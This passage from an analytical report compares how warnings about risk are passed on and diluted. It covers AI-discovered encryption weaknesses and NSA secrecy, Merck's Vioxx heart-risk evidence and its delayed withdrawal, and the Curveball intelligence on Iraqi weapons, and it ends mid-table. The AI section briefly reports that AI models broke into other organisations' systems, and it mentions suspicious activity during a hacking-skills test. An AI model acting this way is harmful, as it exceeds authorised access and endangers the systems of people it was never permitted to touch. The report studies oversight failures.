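The agency may also want lasting controls. Reuters' sources said the agency had shared proposed rules with the companies. The rules would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, limit what commercial users can do, and let the NSA see significant findings first. Reuters could not determine whether the rules would be binding or who would enforce them.

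### How each statement changed the claim

On 2 December the NSA told operators of classified and military systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It said the discoveries, "alongside the existing concerns about quantum computing", posed a significant threat to systems protecting sensitive information. The same day, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director said in a joint statement for a wider audience that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (quoted in Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

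The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two texts. They are compatible if the danger is serious but not yet present, or if it already exists for only a few targets. The Rupture Brief made the conflict look sharper than it was by reporting that the NSA had called the discoveries a significant threat, without mentioning that the agency was describing the combined effect of the discoveries and quantum computers.

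According to Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, NIST (2026), which sets the civilian standards, issued a statement a day later expressing confidence in the post-quantum standards and telling organisations in general to replace older methods faster. This widened the advice beyond national security systems. But NIST based its confidence on research that Anthropic had reported, which Soghoian takes to be papers the company published on 30 November. Those papers concern lattices, the mathematics behind the new standards, and are unrelated to the private findings. A reader could easily have mistaken NIST's reassurance for an assessment of the weaknesses that officials had announced the day before.

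On 5 December the companies narrowed the claim, saying that the weaknesses did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were unrelated to the lattice papers. But they widened it by placing the weaknesses in "the underlying mathematics", which meant that a software update would not be enough. Their reassurance also differed from that of the agencies, which had ruled out a threat that was both immediate and widespread. The companies ruled out any immediate threat "to the public", but neither statement ruled out an immediate danger to a particular embassy or army.

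The companies' plans are more informative than these adjectives. Both had expected to need several more years to finish replacing their own vulnerable encryption, but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027. Moving that quickly is expensive, so they presumably believe the danger could become practical within a few years.

Press accounts varied more. Paoletto reported in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that eight large technology companies had said they strongly supported the government's push. The headline of Bowden's *Do not ignore this. This is no longer a drill* (2026) called this an "emergency statement". The same day, Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. In a later account that fell between these two,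 VandeHei wrote that the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could if they used enough computing power.

### The rumours about broken encryption

Rumours had started before any official spoke. Drudge Retort's *NSA Advises Immediate Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) reproduces a post of 30 November in which WIRED wrote that, "despite doomsday rumors", Anthropic's forthcoming research did not appear to affect the encryption in wide use. The rumours were wrong about that research, the lattice papers, which outside cryptographers judged interesting but no threat to anything in use. But two days later, the government confirmed that other, unpublished discoveries did affect cryptography in use. The rumours may have been garbled accounts of those discoveries, attributed to the wrong papers.

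After the announcement, people tried to fill in the missing details, and Soghoian collects several of these attempts. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said the company had received a briefing, and advised people to assume that the weaknesses affected RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the two main methods that browsers and websites use to establish a secure connection. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, studied which methods the NSA told operators to remove, and inferred that the secret might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thought people were reading too much into the advisories.

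The security writer Bruce Schneier reported hearing from a reliable source that P-256, one of the most common elliptic curves, was "broken". He added that cryptographers use that word differently from most people. A cryptographer may call a method broken once someone finds an attack that takes less computation than the method's designers promised, even if the attack would still cost more than any government could spend. Without that caveat, people can mistake a report of a reduced safety margin for a claim that criminals can read bank transfers.

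No official has confirmed or denied the claim about P-256. The claim that AI has broken AES has much less support. Post-quantum standards replace RSA and elliptic curves but leave AES in place, so the government's recommended remedy would not help if AES had failed.

The uncertainty itself caused harm. Bitcoin depends on elliptic-curve signatures, and its price fell sharply after the announcement. On the day of the companies' statement, the price rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700 but lost the gain by mid-afternoon. Soghoian worries more that frightened organisations will replace their encryption without proper testing and take important systems down.

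### What secrecy protects

There is a good case for withholding the attacks themselves. Organisations need years to replace encryption throughout their systems, and some devices have it built into hardware that nobody can update. Publishing a method before they finish would help attackers much sooner than defenders. According to VandeHei, intelligence officials also feared that China could steal the work from the companies. That fear was reasonable after a summer in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems.

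Secrecy about the existence of the weaknesses is harder to justify. The NSA pointed out in its warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read once they can. Every month an organisation keeps using a weak method adds to that collection. The agency also warned that buying equipment without quantum-resistant protection could create lasting vulnerabilities. A hospital that bought such equipment in September, expecting to have years to replace it, might have chosen differently if it had known what the NSA knew.

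An earlier warning might have made little difference to some defenders. Governments had been urging a move to post-quantum cryptography for years, and operators of national security systems already faced a deadline of 1 January, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026). But Anthropic and OpenAI had heard the same advice and still planned to take several more years. They brought their deadlines forward after learning of the weaknesses, and other organisations might have done the same.

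Refusing to name the methods may also have protected less than officials hoped. If Valsorda could draw an inference from the NSA's list of methods to remove, a foreign intelligence service could too, while a small company with no cryptographer on staff could not.

Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, made the best-known argument for openness in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (Fortune, 4 December). She called for careful disclosure but opposed slowing research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Soghoian, who expects foreign companies to do any research that Americans are forbidden to do, told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". Geller (2026), in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, found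 that large companies and independent experts also thought the controls would harm national security.

Goldwasser's argument allows for withholding a working attack while defenders prepare, so it conflicts mainly with the pause. One of Reuters' sources said that Anthropic had lost nearly two months to the pause, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If that gap applies to cryptography, the pause has used up about two-thirds of the lead. But the estimates are for AI models in general, and a Chinese laboratory with an equally good model might not have been looking for the same weaknesses.

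Whether to pause the research depends on whether an adversary is more likely to steal a discovery or to make it independently. Each new attack that a company develops is something a spy could steal, but a pause would leave defenders unaware of weaknesses that an adversary might find anyway. Nobody has published evidence on either probability, but Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses separately, which suggests that independent discovery is fairly easy for a company with a strong enough model. This favours continuing the research under tight security and warning defenders early, without publishing the attacks.

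### An agency that protects codes and breaks them

The NSA says its work includes both cybersecurity and foreign signals intelligence, which involves intercepting and decoding other countries' communications. A weakness in common encryption therefore endangers the systems the NSA protects, but could also help it spy on others. A rule letting the agency see new findings first would allow it to start repairs sooner, but would also give it a reason to delay telling anyone else.

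In this case the agency did issue a warning, and sooner than the companies had expected, according to VandeHei. Soghoian says many cryptographers mistrust the agency, but he called it the most useful source of technical information in the affair. An agency that can exploit a flaw only while others use the affected method is most believable when it tells them to stop. Its assurance that the threat is not immediate deserves more caution. The companies gave a similar assurance, but they had consulted officials about what to say, so their statement is not an independent check.

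Only people with access to classified information can tell whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses, or what it did with them before December. Soghoian understands that the outside experts who know the details have promised to keep them secret. One of Reuters' sources suggested that the government could also classify the work of foreign cryptographers and then forbid them to see it. In July, by contrast, any competent cryptographer could have told the public that Anthropic was exaggerating.

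The agency's influence may extend beyond cryptography. VandeHei reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". In July a White House official had denied that the White House approves releases. VandeHei does not identify the models, the companies or his sources, so these claims have much less support than the claim about the pause.

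VandeHei also connected this hidden work with an AI task force that President Trump announced on 4 October as the "Super Intelligence Force" (VandeHei calls it the "Super Intelligence Task Force"). Its leader, Jay Clayton, is the director of national intelligence and oversees the NSA. VandeHei thought the agency's role had almost certainly influenced the choice, but this is his inference, not an official statement. The appointment gives the NSA's findings a short route to the president, but it also makes the person who presents them responsible for both the government's spying and its AI policy. NIST, whose standards protect civilian systems, belongs to the Commerce Department and has no comparable route.

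## Rofecoxib, a drug whose heart risk took four years to bring about its withdrawal, 2000 to 2004

Much of the evidence about the AI cases is still secret or comes from the companies themselves. The record on rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx, is much more complete, because lawsuits and a Senate inquiry made public company emails and the regulator's internal arguments. Merck launched the drug in May 1999. In March 2000 it completed a trial in which patients on rofecoxib had five times as many heart attacks as patients on an older painkiller. Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004, by which time about 80 million people had taken it.

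### How a side effect reaches the label

Pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines after approval, depends on a chain of intermediaries. A patient tells a doctor about a new symptom. A doctor who suspects the drug may report it to the regulator or to the manufacturer, which must forward serious cases to the regulator. The regulator looks for patterns, sometimes consults a committee of outside experts, and changes the drug's label, the official instructions on who should take it and what could go wrong. The finding then returns to doctors and patients, who are the defenders in this case because they can stop using the drug.

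The Netherlands, Britain and Denmark set up the first national reporting systems in the 1960s, according to *Pharmacists' Experiences on Adverse Drug Reactions in Saudi Arabia*, and an international programme followed the thalidomide disaster. In the United States, a manufacturer now has 15 calendar days to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about a reaction that is both serious and unexpected. "Serious" includes death, danger to life, a stay in hospital, lasting disability and birth defects, and "unexpected" means that the label does not list the reaction. The European Union also allows 15 days for serious reactions. Under its guidance, the clock starts when anyone working for the company hears of the case, even a sales representative or a contractor. The American AI laws leave open whose knowledge starts the clock.

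The 15-day rule cannot help with reports that doctors never send. Hazell and Shakir's 2006 review found 37 studies from 12 countries, with 43 estimates of the share of reactions that went unreported, according to *Optimizing classification of diseases through language model analysis of symptoms*. The median was 94%, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%. For particular serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was 85%. According to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, the studies compared official reports with the number of reactions expected from closer monitoring in hospitals or general practices.

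The 94% is the midpoint of widely varying studies, so it does not describe any one country's system, and some of the missing reports would have been about mild reactions that regulators already knew about. But doctors also fail to report severe reactions. In Canada they reported only 4% of 674 cases of a life-threatening skin reaction over six years, while one Australian hospital reported 72% of its severe skin reactions. If a typical system loses 94% of reactions at the first handover, the regulator would receive only 6% even if every later handover were perfect.

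Heart attacks are also hard to trace to a drug because they are common. Suppose a doctor has 50 elderly patients on a painkiller, and 1% of such people have a heart attack in a normal year, so the doctor would expect to see one every two years. If the drug doubled the risk, the doctor would expect one a year, and would have no reason to connect any of them with the drug. Only a comparison of large groups could reveal the danger.

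### What Merck and the FDA suspected before the trial

Older painkillers block two enzymes, and blocking one of them can damage the stomach. Merck designed rofecoxib to block only the other. But the enzyme that rofecoxib does not block also helps blood to clot, so the older drugs may slightly reduce the risk of a heart attack, while rofecoxib would not.

Gurkirpal Singh, a rheumatologist and former Merck consultant, testified in the Senate Finance Committee's *FDA, Merck and Vioxx* (2004) that by November 1996 Merck's scientists were discussing the possibility that rofecoxib might look worse for the heart in a comparison with an older painkiller, even if it did no harm itself. In early 1997 one of them warned that if the company kept aspirin out of a trial, patients on rofecoxib might have enough extra heart attacks to "kill the drug". Merck did not raise the question with doctors.

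Before approval, the FDA's reviewer noticed that 12 of 1,631 patients on rofecoxib in Merck's early studies had a cardiovascular problem, compared with 1 of 412 on a placebo. The rate was about three times as high on rofecoxib, but with a single case in the placebo group, the difference could easily have been due to chance. The reviewer wrote that only a larger body of data could answer the question. The FDA approved the drug in a six-month priority review without requiring Merck to collect that data first.

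### The VIGOR trial

The larger body of data came from VIGOR, a trial that Merck ran to show that rofecoxib was easier on the stomach. It randomly assigned 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis to rofecoxib, at twice the dose approved for the more common osteoarthritis, or to naproxen, an older painkiller. Patients could not take aspirin.

While the trial was running, only its safety board could compare the two groups. In November 1999 the board learned that 79 patients on rofecoxib had died or had serious heart problems, against 41 on naproxen. It considered the numbers small and let the trial continue. In December the risk on rofecoxib was still about twice that on naproxen. The board again let the trial continue but asked Merck to plan a separate analysis of the heart problems.

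The numbers were large enough that, if the two drugs had been equally risky, chance would have produced so wide a gap less than once in a thousand trials. In the board's defence, it was watching many outcomes at once, and stopping early might have left the question about the stomach unanswered. The trial also had no placebo group, so the board could not tell whether rofecoxib was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them. Testing Treatments notes that people later raised questions about conflicts of interest among the board's members.

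The final results confirmed that rofecoxib roughly halved serious stomach problems. But there were 20 heart attacks among patients on rofecoxib and 4 among those on naproxen, or about one extra heart attack for every 250 patients over an average of eight months. Singh pointed out that patients on rofecoxib also had more serious adverse events and more hospital stays overall, so in this trial they were no better off than patients on naproxen.

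### Naproxen as the explanation

*The New England Journal of Medicine* published the VIGOR trial results in November 2000. The paper gave the risk of stomach problems on rofecoxib relative to naproxen, which is the usual way round. For heart attacks it reversed the comparison, giving the risk on naproxen relative to rofecoxib as 0.2. *How Vioxx Exposed Conflicts of Interest at the Food and Drug Administration* (Berman, 2021) finds no good reason for the switch. The 0.2 presents the result as a benefit of naproxen, and readers have to invert it to see that rofecoxib patients had about five times as many heart attacks.

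The paper reporting the trial suggested that naproxen protects the heart as aspirin does. Merck's scientists had discussed the same idea in 1996, so it was not invented to excuse a bad result. But to account for the whole difference between the two drugs, naproxen would have to prevent about 80% of heart attacks, far more than aspirin does. No placebo-controlled trial had shown that it prevented any. Later studies of patient records put the reduction at about 14%, which would still leave rofecoxib with more than four times the normal risk in this trial.

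Berman's own argument against the theory is weaker. Berman writes that naproxen cannot have been protective because heart problems in the naproxen group rose during the trial. The graph behind this claim shows a running total, which cannot fall.

### The three missing heart attacks

The published figures left out three of the 20 heart attacks among patients taking rofecoxib. *Expression of Concern*, a notice by the journal's editors (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005), disclosed that at least two of the study's authors knew about those three by 5 July 2000, four and a half months before publication. Someone had also deleted other data on heart problems from the manuscript two days before the authors first submitted it.

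| Heart attacks in VIGOR | Rofecoxib, as published | Rofecoxib, complete | Naproxen |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 17 | 20 | 4 |
| Patients who should have been on aspirin for their hearts | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| All other patients | 9 | 12 | 4 |

The three cases raised the overall ratio only slightly, from 4.25 to 5, but they mattered more in the bottom row. The published paper suggested that the danger was mostly confined to a small group who should have been taking aspirin anyway, so a doctor could conclude that everyone else was fairly safe. With all the cases included, the other patients had three times as many heart attacks on rofecoxib, although there were so few cases that this could just about have been chance.

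The authors replied that the three heart attacks happened after the trial's cut-off date for heart data, 10 February 2000, and did not alter their conclusions. But the cut-off for stomach problems was about a month later, so the trial had more time to record the drug's benefit than its harm. Singh told the Senate that he had never seen the paper's heart data described as preliminary until shortly before the 2004 hearing.

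The FDA had the full count and made it public in 2001. The journal's editors saw it that year, assumed the extra cases had come too late for the paper, and did not publish their notice until December 2005. The journal also had a stake in the article. According to Berman, it sold 929,000 reprints, mostly to Merck, and its editor later acknowledged that lax editing might have helped the authors make misleading claims.

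### Twenty-two months to change the label

Merck gave the VIGOR findings to the FDA in June 2000, about three months after the trial ended. The FDA changed the label on 11 April 2002, so nearly all the delay came after the regulator had the evidence.

An FDA reviewer, Shari Targum, rejected the naproxen theory as unproven and wrote that, for the heart, "naproxen would be the preferred drug". On 8 February 2001 the FDA put the question to an advisory committee of outside experts. Merck's briefing for the meeting, *FDA Advisory Committee Background Information* (2001), contained further evidence that naproxen acts on blood clotting. A Merck scientist told the committee that rofecoxib's heart risk was similar to that of a placebo.

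Steven Nissen, a cardiologist on the committee, asked whether the naproxen group had unusually few heart attacks or the rofecoxib group unusually many. He thought naproxen's protective effect explained at least part of the difference, and advised the FDA not to "overstate the issue of risk" on the label. Another member said further studies "are always warranted". That was true, but it made a specific and urgent gap in the evidence sound routine. A placebo-controlled trial would have answered Nissen's question, but nobody required Merck to run one.

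Berman blames conflicts of interest, since seven of the ten invited experts had declared interests of some kind. These interests may have had some influence, but Nissen, whom Berman accuses of playing down the danger, co-wrote a paper six months later that warned doctors about the heart risks of this class of drug. Berman also claims that members with financial ties voted to approve rofecoxib, but the newspaper article Berman cites is about a different panel, which met in 2005.

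Merck continued to promote the drug. Its sales staff showed doctors a card that made rofecoxib look 8 to 11 times safer than other anti-inflammatory drugs and did not mention VIGOR. In September 2001 the FDA sent Merck a warning letter that called its claim of a "favorable cardiovascular safety profile" "simply incomprehensible". Singh testified that when he kept asking for unpublished data, a Merck vice-president complained to Singh's superiors at Stanford. The threats stopped after a colleague wrote to Merck's chief executive, Raymond Gilmartin, and Singh said the company had answered his questions promptly ever since.

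The FDA could not order a new label, so it had to negotiate the wording with Merck. The new label put the heart attacks under "Precautions" rather than the more prominent "Warnings". It also cited trials in Alzheimer's patients, in which rofecoxib had caused no more heart attacks than a placebo, but left out that almost twice as many patients had died on rofecoxib as on the placebo. David Graham, a scientist in the FDA's Office of Drug Safety, testified that the change had no effect on how often doctors prescribed the high dose.

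### A trial about polyps

Merck considered a large study of rofecoxib's effects on the heart but never ran one. Singh quoted a company slide, reported in *The New York Times*, that saw "no compelling marketing need" for such a study. The decisive evidence came from APPROVe, a trial of whether rofecoxib could prevent growths in the bowel. The trial involved 2,587 patients, according to *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008), and compared the drug at its ordinary dose with a placebo, so no one could attribute any difference in heart risk to naproxen.

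In the APPROVe trial, 46 patients on rofecoxib had a heart attack, stroke or other clotting problem, compared with 26 on the placebo. Nissen (2006) recounts in *ADAPT* that the safety board recommended stopping the trial, and Merck withdrew the drug within days. The company could act fast when the evidence had only one plausible interpretation. Singh called the discovery "a lucky break for patients", because Merck had not designed the trial to find a heart risk.

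Merck said at the time that the risk appeared only after 18 months of use, which would have reassured most former patients but was probably wrong. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) used British patient records and found a higher risk in people who had taken the drug continuously for three to six months.

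Merck has always denied wrongdoing. Heinley (2006) called any suggestion that the company acted improperly "simply false" in *Merck's Actions Surrounding Vioxx*, a letter written on its behalf. In 2007 Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the lawsuits, without admitting fault. Gilmartin told the Senate that his wife had taken the drug until the day Merck withdrew it, which suggests that he believed the naproxen explanation. If so, he had an interest in believing it, and nobody below him had run the study that could have disproved it.

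### When the risk was visible

Soon after the withdrawal, Jüni and colleagues (2004), in *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib*, pooled 18 randomised trials in the order their results became available. In the trials available by the end of 2000, patients on rofecoxib had 2.3 times as many heart attacks as those on other treatments, with a plausible range of 1.2 to 4.3. They concluded that the drug should have been withdrawn "several years earlier".

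Jüni and colleagues' case depends heavily on VIGOR, which supplied 24 of the 52 heart attacks. Before they added it, the pooled trials showed no clear difference. The ratio was also 2.9 in trials against naproxen but only 1.04 in trials against a placebo, as expected under Merck's theory. They answered, correctly, that chance could easily explain the gap, but this means the data could not rule out Merck's theory. They had better evidence against it in the 11 studies of patient records, from which they calculated naproxen's modest 14% benefit. Those studies appeared between 2000 and 2004, so nobody could have made that calculation in 2000.

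A later analysis by Ross and colleagues avoided the naproxen problem by using only Merck's placebo-controlled trials, including unpublished ones. By December 2000, patients on rofecoxib had 2.18 times the rate of deaths and clotting problems of patients on placebo, according to HealthDay's *Rofecoxib cardiovascular risk apparent in late 2000*. The figure fell to 1.35 times by June 2001, and was 1.39 in April 2002 and 1.43 by September 2004. The first estimate came from few cases and could have been due to chance, but by April 2002, the month of the label change, chance was an unlikely explanation.

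Patient records might also have helped. Moslemzadeh and colleagues compared British patients' use of rofecoxib just before a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with the same patients' use in earlier months. This method would have revealed a higher risk two years after the drug's launch, and a more conventional method would have done so after three. The early estimate of a nearly fourfold risk is probably too high. Use of the drug was growing, so patients were more likely to be taking it just before the event than in earlier months, even if it did them no harm. The researchers also knew which side effect to look for.

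The drug had been on the market for two years by May 2001, six months after the VIGOR paper. The records would not have given the first warning, but researchers could have used them to test Merck's explanation for it without waiting for a new trial. By the end of 2000, the evidence justified a prominent warning and a compulsory study. By the spring of 2002, about two and a half years before Merck withdrew the drug, the evidence justified withdrawal, at least for patients who could take something else.

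### David Graham and the FDA

Graham had begun his own study after reading the VIGOR results. Working with the health provider Kaiser Permanente, he found that patients on high-dose rofecoxib were 3.7 times as likely to suffer a heart attack or sudden cardiac death as patients on Celebrex, its main competitor. Patients on the ordinary dose were 1.5 times as likely. In August 2004 he prepared a poster for a conference in France. The poster concluded that doctors should not prescribe the high dose.

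Graham told the Senate that managers pressed him to change this conclusion and said he could not present the work otherwise. The director of the Office of New Drugs, which had approved rofecoxib, suggested by email that he revise it because the FDA was "not contemplating" a warning against the high dose. At a meeting on 22 September, a senior manager in Graham's own office called the study "a scientific rumor". Merck withdrew the drug eight days later.

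The night before the hearing, the FDA's acting head, Lester Crawford, called Graham "a maverick who did not follow Agency protocols". Senator Charles Grassley, who led the inquiry, answered that Graham's immediate supervisor had praised the paper as "an excellent study". Sandra Kweder, who testified for the FDA, defended the agency's record, saying it had worked with Merck to inform doctors and get more research done.

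The agency's one reasonable concern was that an employee who says at a conference whether doctors should prescribe a dose may seem to speak for the regulator, since that is a regulatory decision. Managers could have asked Graham to present the numbers and leave out the advice. The email he described went further, using the FDA's existing policy as a reason to change a scientist's conclusion. Congress's auditors reported in 2006 that the FDA lacked a clear process for making decisions about the safety of drugs already on sale, which supports Graham's broader criticism but not his account of particular conversations.

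Graham blamed the FDA's structure. The office that approved a drug also decided whether to act against it, so a warning meant admitting a possible mistake, and his own office could only try to persuade it. He also objected that the FDA treated a drug as safe until someone was 95% certain that it was not, and compared this to leaving an umbrella at home when the chance of rain is 80%. The comparison is loose, because statistical significance is not the probability that a drug is dangerous, but he was right that the rule put the burden of proof on those who suspected harm.

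Critics of the drug also exaggerated. Singh described the fivefold risk in VIGOR as a "500% increase", but it was a 400% increase. Graham's study implied nearly 28,000 additional heart attacks and sudden deaths in the United States, but he told the Senate that 88,000 to 139,000 was more realistic, a range he got by applying the risks from Merck's trials to the whole country. Moslemzadeh and colleagues mention a potential 1.3 million extra cases worldwide. That number depends on all 80 million users having taken the drug for as long as the patients in APPROVe, who were on a three-year course, but many people take a painkiller for only a few weeks.

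### Why regulators acted within weeks in 2021

The chain worked much faster in March 2021, when some people developed a rare clotting disorder after receiving AstraZeneca's covid-19 vaccine. Denmark suspended the vaccine on 11 March and Germany on 15 March. On 7 April the European Medicines Agency (EMA) concluded that the vaccine was possibly linked to the disorder and added the disorder to the listed side effects. The same day, Britain advised people under 30 to have a different vaccine. These steps came less than four weeks after Denmark's suspension, compared with 22 months for the rofecoxib label.

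The danger to each person was far smaller than with rofecoxib. By the end of March the British regulator had counted 79 cases, 19 of them fatal, after about 20 million doses. This is about 4 cases per million doses, while VIGOR found about 4 extra heart attacks per thousand patients.

But the clotting disorder was easy to notice. It combined clots in unusual places, such as the veins that drain the brain, with a shortage of the blood cells that form clots. Doctors almost never see the two together, especially in healthy young adults. They also knew the exact date of each patient's injection. German officials knew of seven cases of clots in the brain's veins among 1.6 million vaccinated people, when they would have expected about one. By chance alone, seven or more cases would occur in only about one in 12,000 groups of that size. Within weeks, researchers had found an antibody that explained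 how the vaccine could cause the disorder.

The response was also faster because doctors and journalists were watching the vaccines closely, most countries had other vaccines to offer, and governments could change their own vaccination programmes without negotiating with AstraZeneca. But the speed made some people more reluctant to be vaccinated during a pandemic that was killing thousands every day.

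### The reforms and their effect

The FDA reviewed the whole class of painkillers at a joint meeting of two advisory committees in February 2005. The committees recommended stringent "black box" warnings for two similar drugs, Celebrex and Bextra, and the agency later asked Pfizer to withdraw Bextra, according to *Getting It Right*.

Congress passed broader reforms in 2007. The FDA can now order a company to study a suspected risk after approval or to change a drug's label, and disputes over label changes are normally limited to about three months. Companies must register most trials and post their results publicly, which makes it harder to leave an unfavorable trial unmentioned. The law also required the FDA to build a system for searching the medical records of at least 100 million people, now called Sentinel. In 2012 the European Union created a drug safety committee within the EMA, and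 that committee handled the vaccine cases in 2021.

It is hard to tell whether these reforms have shortened delays. Onakpoya and colleagues reviewed 462 medicines that at least one country withdrew between 1953 and 2013 because of side effects. Half the withdrawals came more than six years after the first report of the reaction, and the interval did not consistently shrink over time. But their data end soon after the reforms began, so they are weak evidence about the reforms' effect. The vaccine response was quick, but a rare and striking disorder during a pandemic is an easy test of the reforms.

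Sentinel has at least helped the FDA check an alarm. When doctors sent in many reports of bleeding in patients on a new blood thinner, dabigatran, the FDA searched Sentinel's records and found in 2012 that these patients bled no more often than those on the older drug, warfarin. Doctors had probably been reporting dabigatran's side effects more readily because it was new. Without the records, the FDA might have frightened patients away from a useful medicine.

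### How far the comparison with AI goes

As with the VIGOR result, the company that wants to sell the product designs the test for dangerous capabilities, sees the result first and writes the main account of it. People can also keep believing an innocent explanation after the evidence stops supporting it. In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff saw suspicious activity in a test of hacking skills, had a reasonable innocent explanation for it, and let the test continue. Merck's theory about naproxen was reasonable too. But such explanations need prompt testing by someone who would not mind disproving them, and neither company arranged that.

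The analogy to rofecoxib fails because the drug's harm could be counted. Critics could compare 20 heart attacks among patients taking rofecoxib with 4 among those taking naproxen, and when that comparison proved ambiguous, a later trial could use a placebo instead of naproxen. A test of whether a model can help with a biological weapon measures the model's capability, but not how many people will try to make one, how many would have succeeded without the model, or how many will die. More testing would measure the capability more precisely but would not provide those numbers.

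Waiting for injuries before acting is also much riskier for AI regulators than for drug regulators, though most AI reporting deadlines start only after harm. A drug that doubles the risk of heart attacks harms people one at a time, and withdrawing it stops the harm. A single attack with a biological weapon could kill thousands before anyone filed a report, and a developer cannot recall a model that a thief has copied.

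Publishing the VIGOR results in full would have embarrassed Merck but could not have caused a heart attack. AI developers can have an honest reason for secrecy that Merck lacked, as they did with the encryption weaknesses. This makes concealment harder to recognise, because a company that wants secrecy for commercial reasons can give the same explanation.

The closest parallel to a capability finding in the rofecoxib case is a 1996 discussion inside Merck, when scientists saw a possible danger before any trial had shown harm. No rule required Merck to disclose this discussion, and the public learned of it only through lawsuits over the heart attacks that followed. If an AI developer restricts a model because of a similar warning and no attack takes place, there may be no lawsuit to make its files public and no count of injuries to show whether the restriction was necessary.

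## Intelligence on Iraqi weapons, and the caveats lost before it reached ministers, 2000 to 2003

The people who passed on the evidence about rofecoxib played down a real danger. Before the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, American and British intelligence agencies made the opposite mistake by telling their governments that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Investigators found no significant stockpiles after the invasion. The WMD Commission (2005), a presidential inquiry led by the judge Laurence Silberman and the former governor Charles Robb, called the American agencies "dead wrong" in almost all their judgements about these weapons. The commission and the British inquiries that reported in 2004 and 2016 all had access to secret papers, so the record shows where many of the caveats disappeared.

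### From an informant to a minister

Intelligence from human sources starts with an informant talking to a case officer, the official who handles him. The informant may be repeating what a friend told him, and the officer may have to translate it. The officer then writes a report that conceals the informant's identity, since exposure could get him killed. Its readers therefore cannot judge his motives or whether he was in a position to know what he claims. The Butler Review, *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), explains that generally only the agency that collected the information can check either.

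Analysts, who know the subject but seldom know the informant, compare the report with other evidence. In Britain, a staff of about 30 in the Cabinet Office then drafts an assessment for the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), which brings together the heads of the intelligence agencies and senior officials from other departments. JIC assessments do not record dissent, so a minister cannot tell whether the members agreed easily. The American equivalent, a National Intelligence Estimate, does record disagreement between agencies.

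Leaders often receive a shorter version of the intelligence. The WMD Commission's *Case Study* criticises the President's Daily Brief, a set of short articles whose headlines conveyed no uncertainty. Frequent articles on one topic also seemed to confirm each other, even when they all relied on the same source. A public statement has to leave out still more, because a minister cannot reveal secret sources to defend it.

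Secrecy encourages uncertainty absorption because it gives every stage a good reason to withhold the evidence behind its conclusion. It can also make the conclusion more persuasive. The Butler Review warned that the special handling of intelligence gives it a "mystique of omniscience". Some readers believed that "intelligence indicates" and "intelligence shows" stood for different strengths of evidence, but the drafters were just writing ordinary English.

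### Curveball and the mobile laboratories

In early 2000, an Iraqi chemical engineer in Germany, code-named Curveball, began telling German intelligence that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile plants. The Germans passed his account to the Defense HUMINT Service, a branch of the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which had sent out almost 100 reports by September 2001, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*.

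The Germans would not let the CIA question the Iraqi defector known as Curveball. They said that he refused to speak to Americans and that he spoke no English. The one American who met him, a Defense Department official on loan to the CIA, did so in May 2000 and found that his English was excellent. The official also thought that Curveball had a hangover, and worried about his reliability.

Nobody who passed on the reports took responsibility for checking the source. The Defense HUMINT Service regarded itself as a "conduit" and left the question to the analysts, who checked whether his story was plausible and found that it was. American contractors confirmed that the design he described would work, but neither finding showed that Iraq had built such a plant.

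In 2001 two foreign intelligence services pointed out that satellite pictures showed a wall across the path Curveball said the trucks used. The analysts set this aside, speculating that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive the satellites. They also attributed the failure to find any mobile plants to concealment. A CIA memorandum for a senior policymaker stated that "years of fruitless searches" by United Nations inspectors "indicate they are well hidden".

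This reasoning was wrong because a failed search can never be a reason to become more confident that the plants exist. If they are well hidden, each failed search should still lower confidence, but only slightly. Suppose an analyst is 80% sure that the plants exist, and that each search has a 10% chance of finding them if they do. One failed search should lower the analyst's confidence to 78%, and ten independent ones should lower it to 58%.

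Errors also arose as reports passed between agencies. Britain's Secret Intelligence Service (SIS) received reports from a source the Butler Review does not name, but whose story matches Curveball's. The reports SIS received contained a technical mistake. Correct reports would have shown that the plants produced a wet slurry, which does not keep as well as dried agent and is unsuitable for stockpiling. Britain would then have lacked its main evidence that Iraq had recently made stocks of biological weapons, even if everything the source said had been true.

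It is unclear how much the Americans' version had changed. Five senior German intelligence officials told Drogin and Goetz of the Los Angeles Times they had warned the United States that Curveball never claimed to have produced germ weapons or seen anyone else do so. But the WMD Commission found that he had claimed to be present at a production site when an accident killed 12 workers. Either his account changed on its way to Washington, or the officials later remembered their warnings as clearer than they were. His interview transcripts might have settled this, but the Germans refused to give them to the CIA before the war, according to the National Security Archive.

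### How "suggests" became "has"

American statements about Iraqi biological weapons grew much firmer between 2000 and 2003, although nearly all the evidence about mobile plants still came from Curveball.

| Date | Statement | Wording |
|---|---|---|
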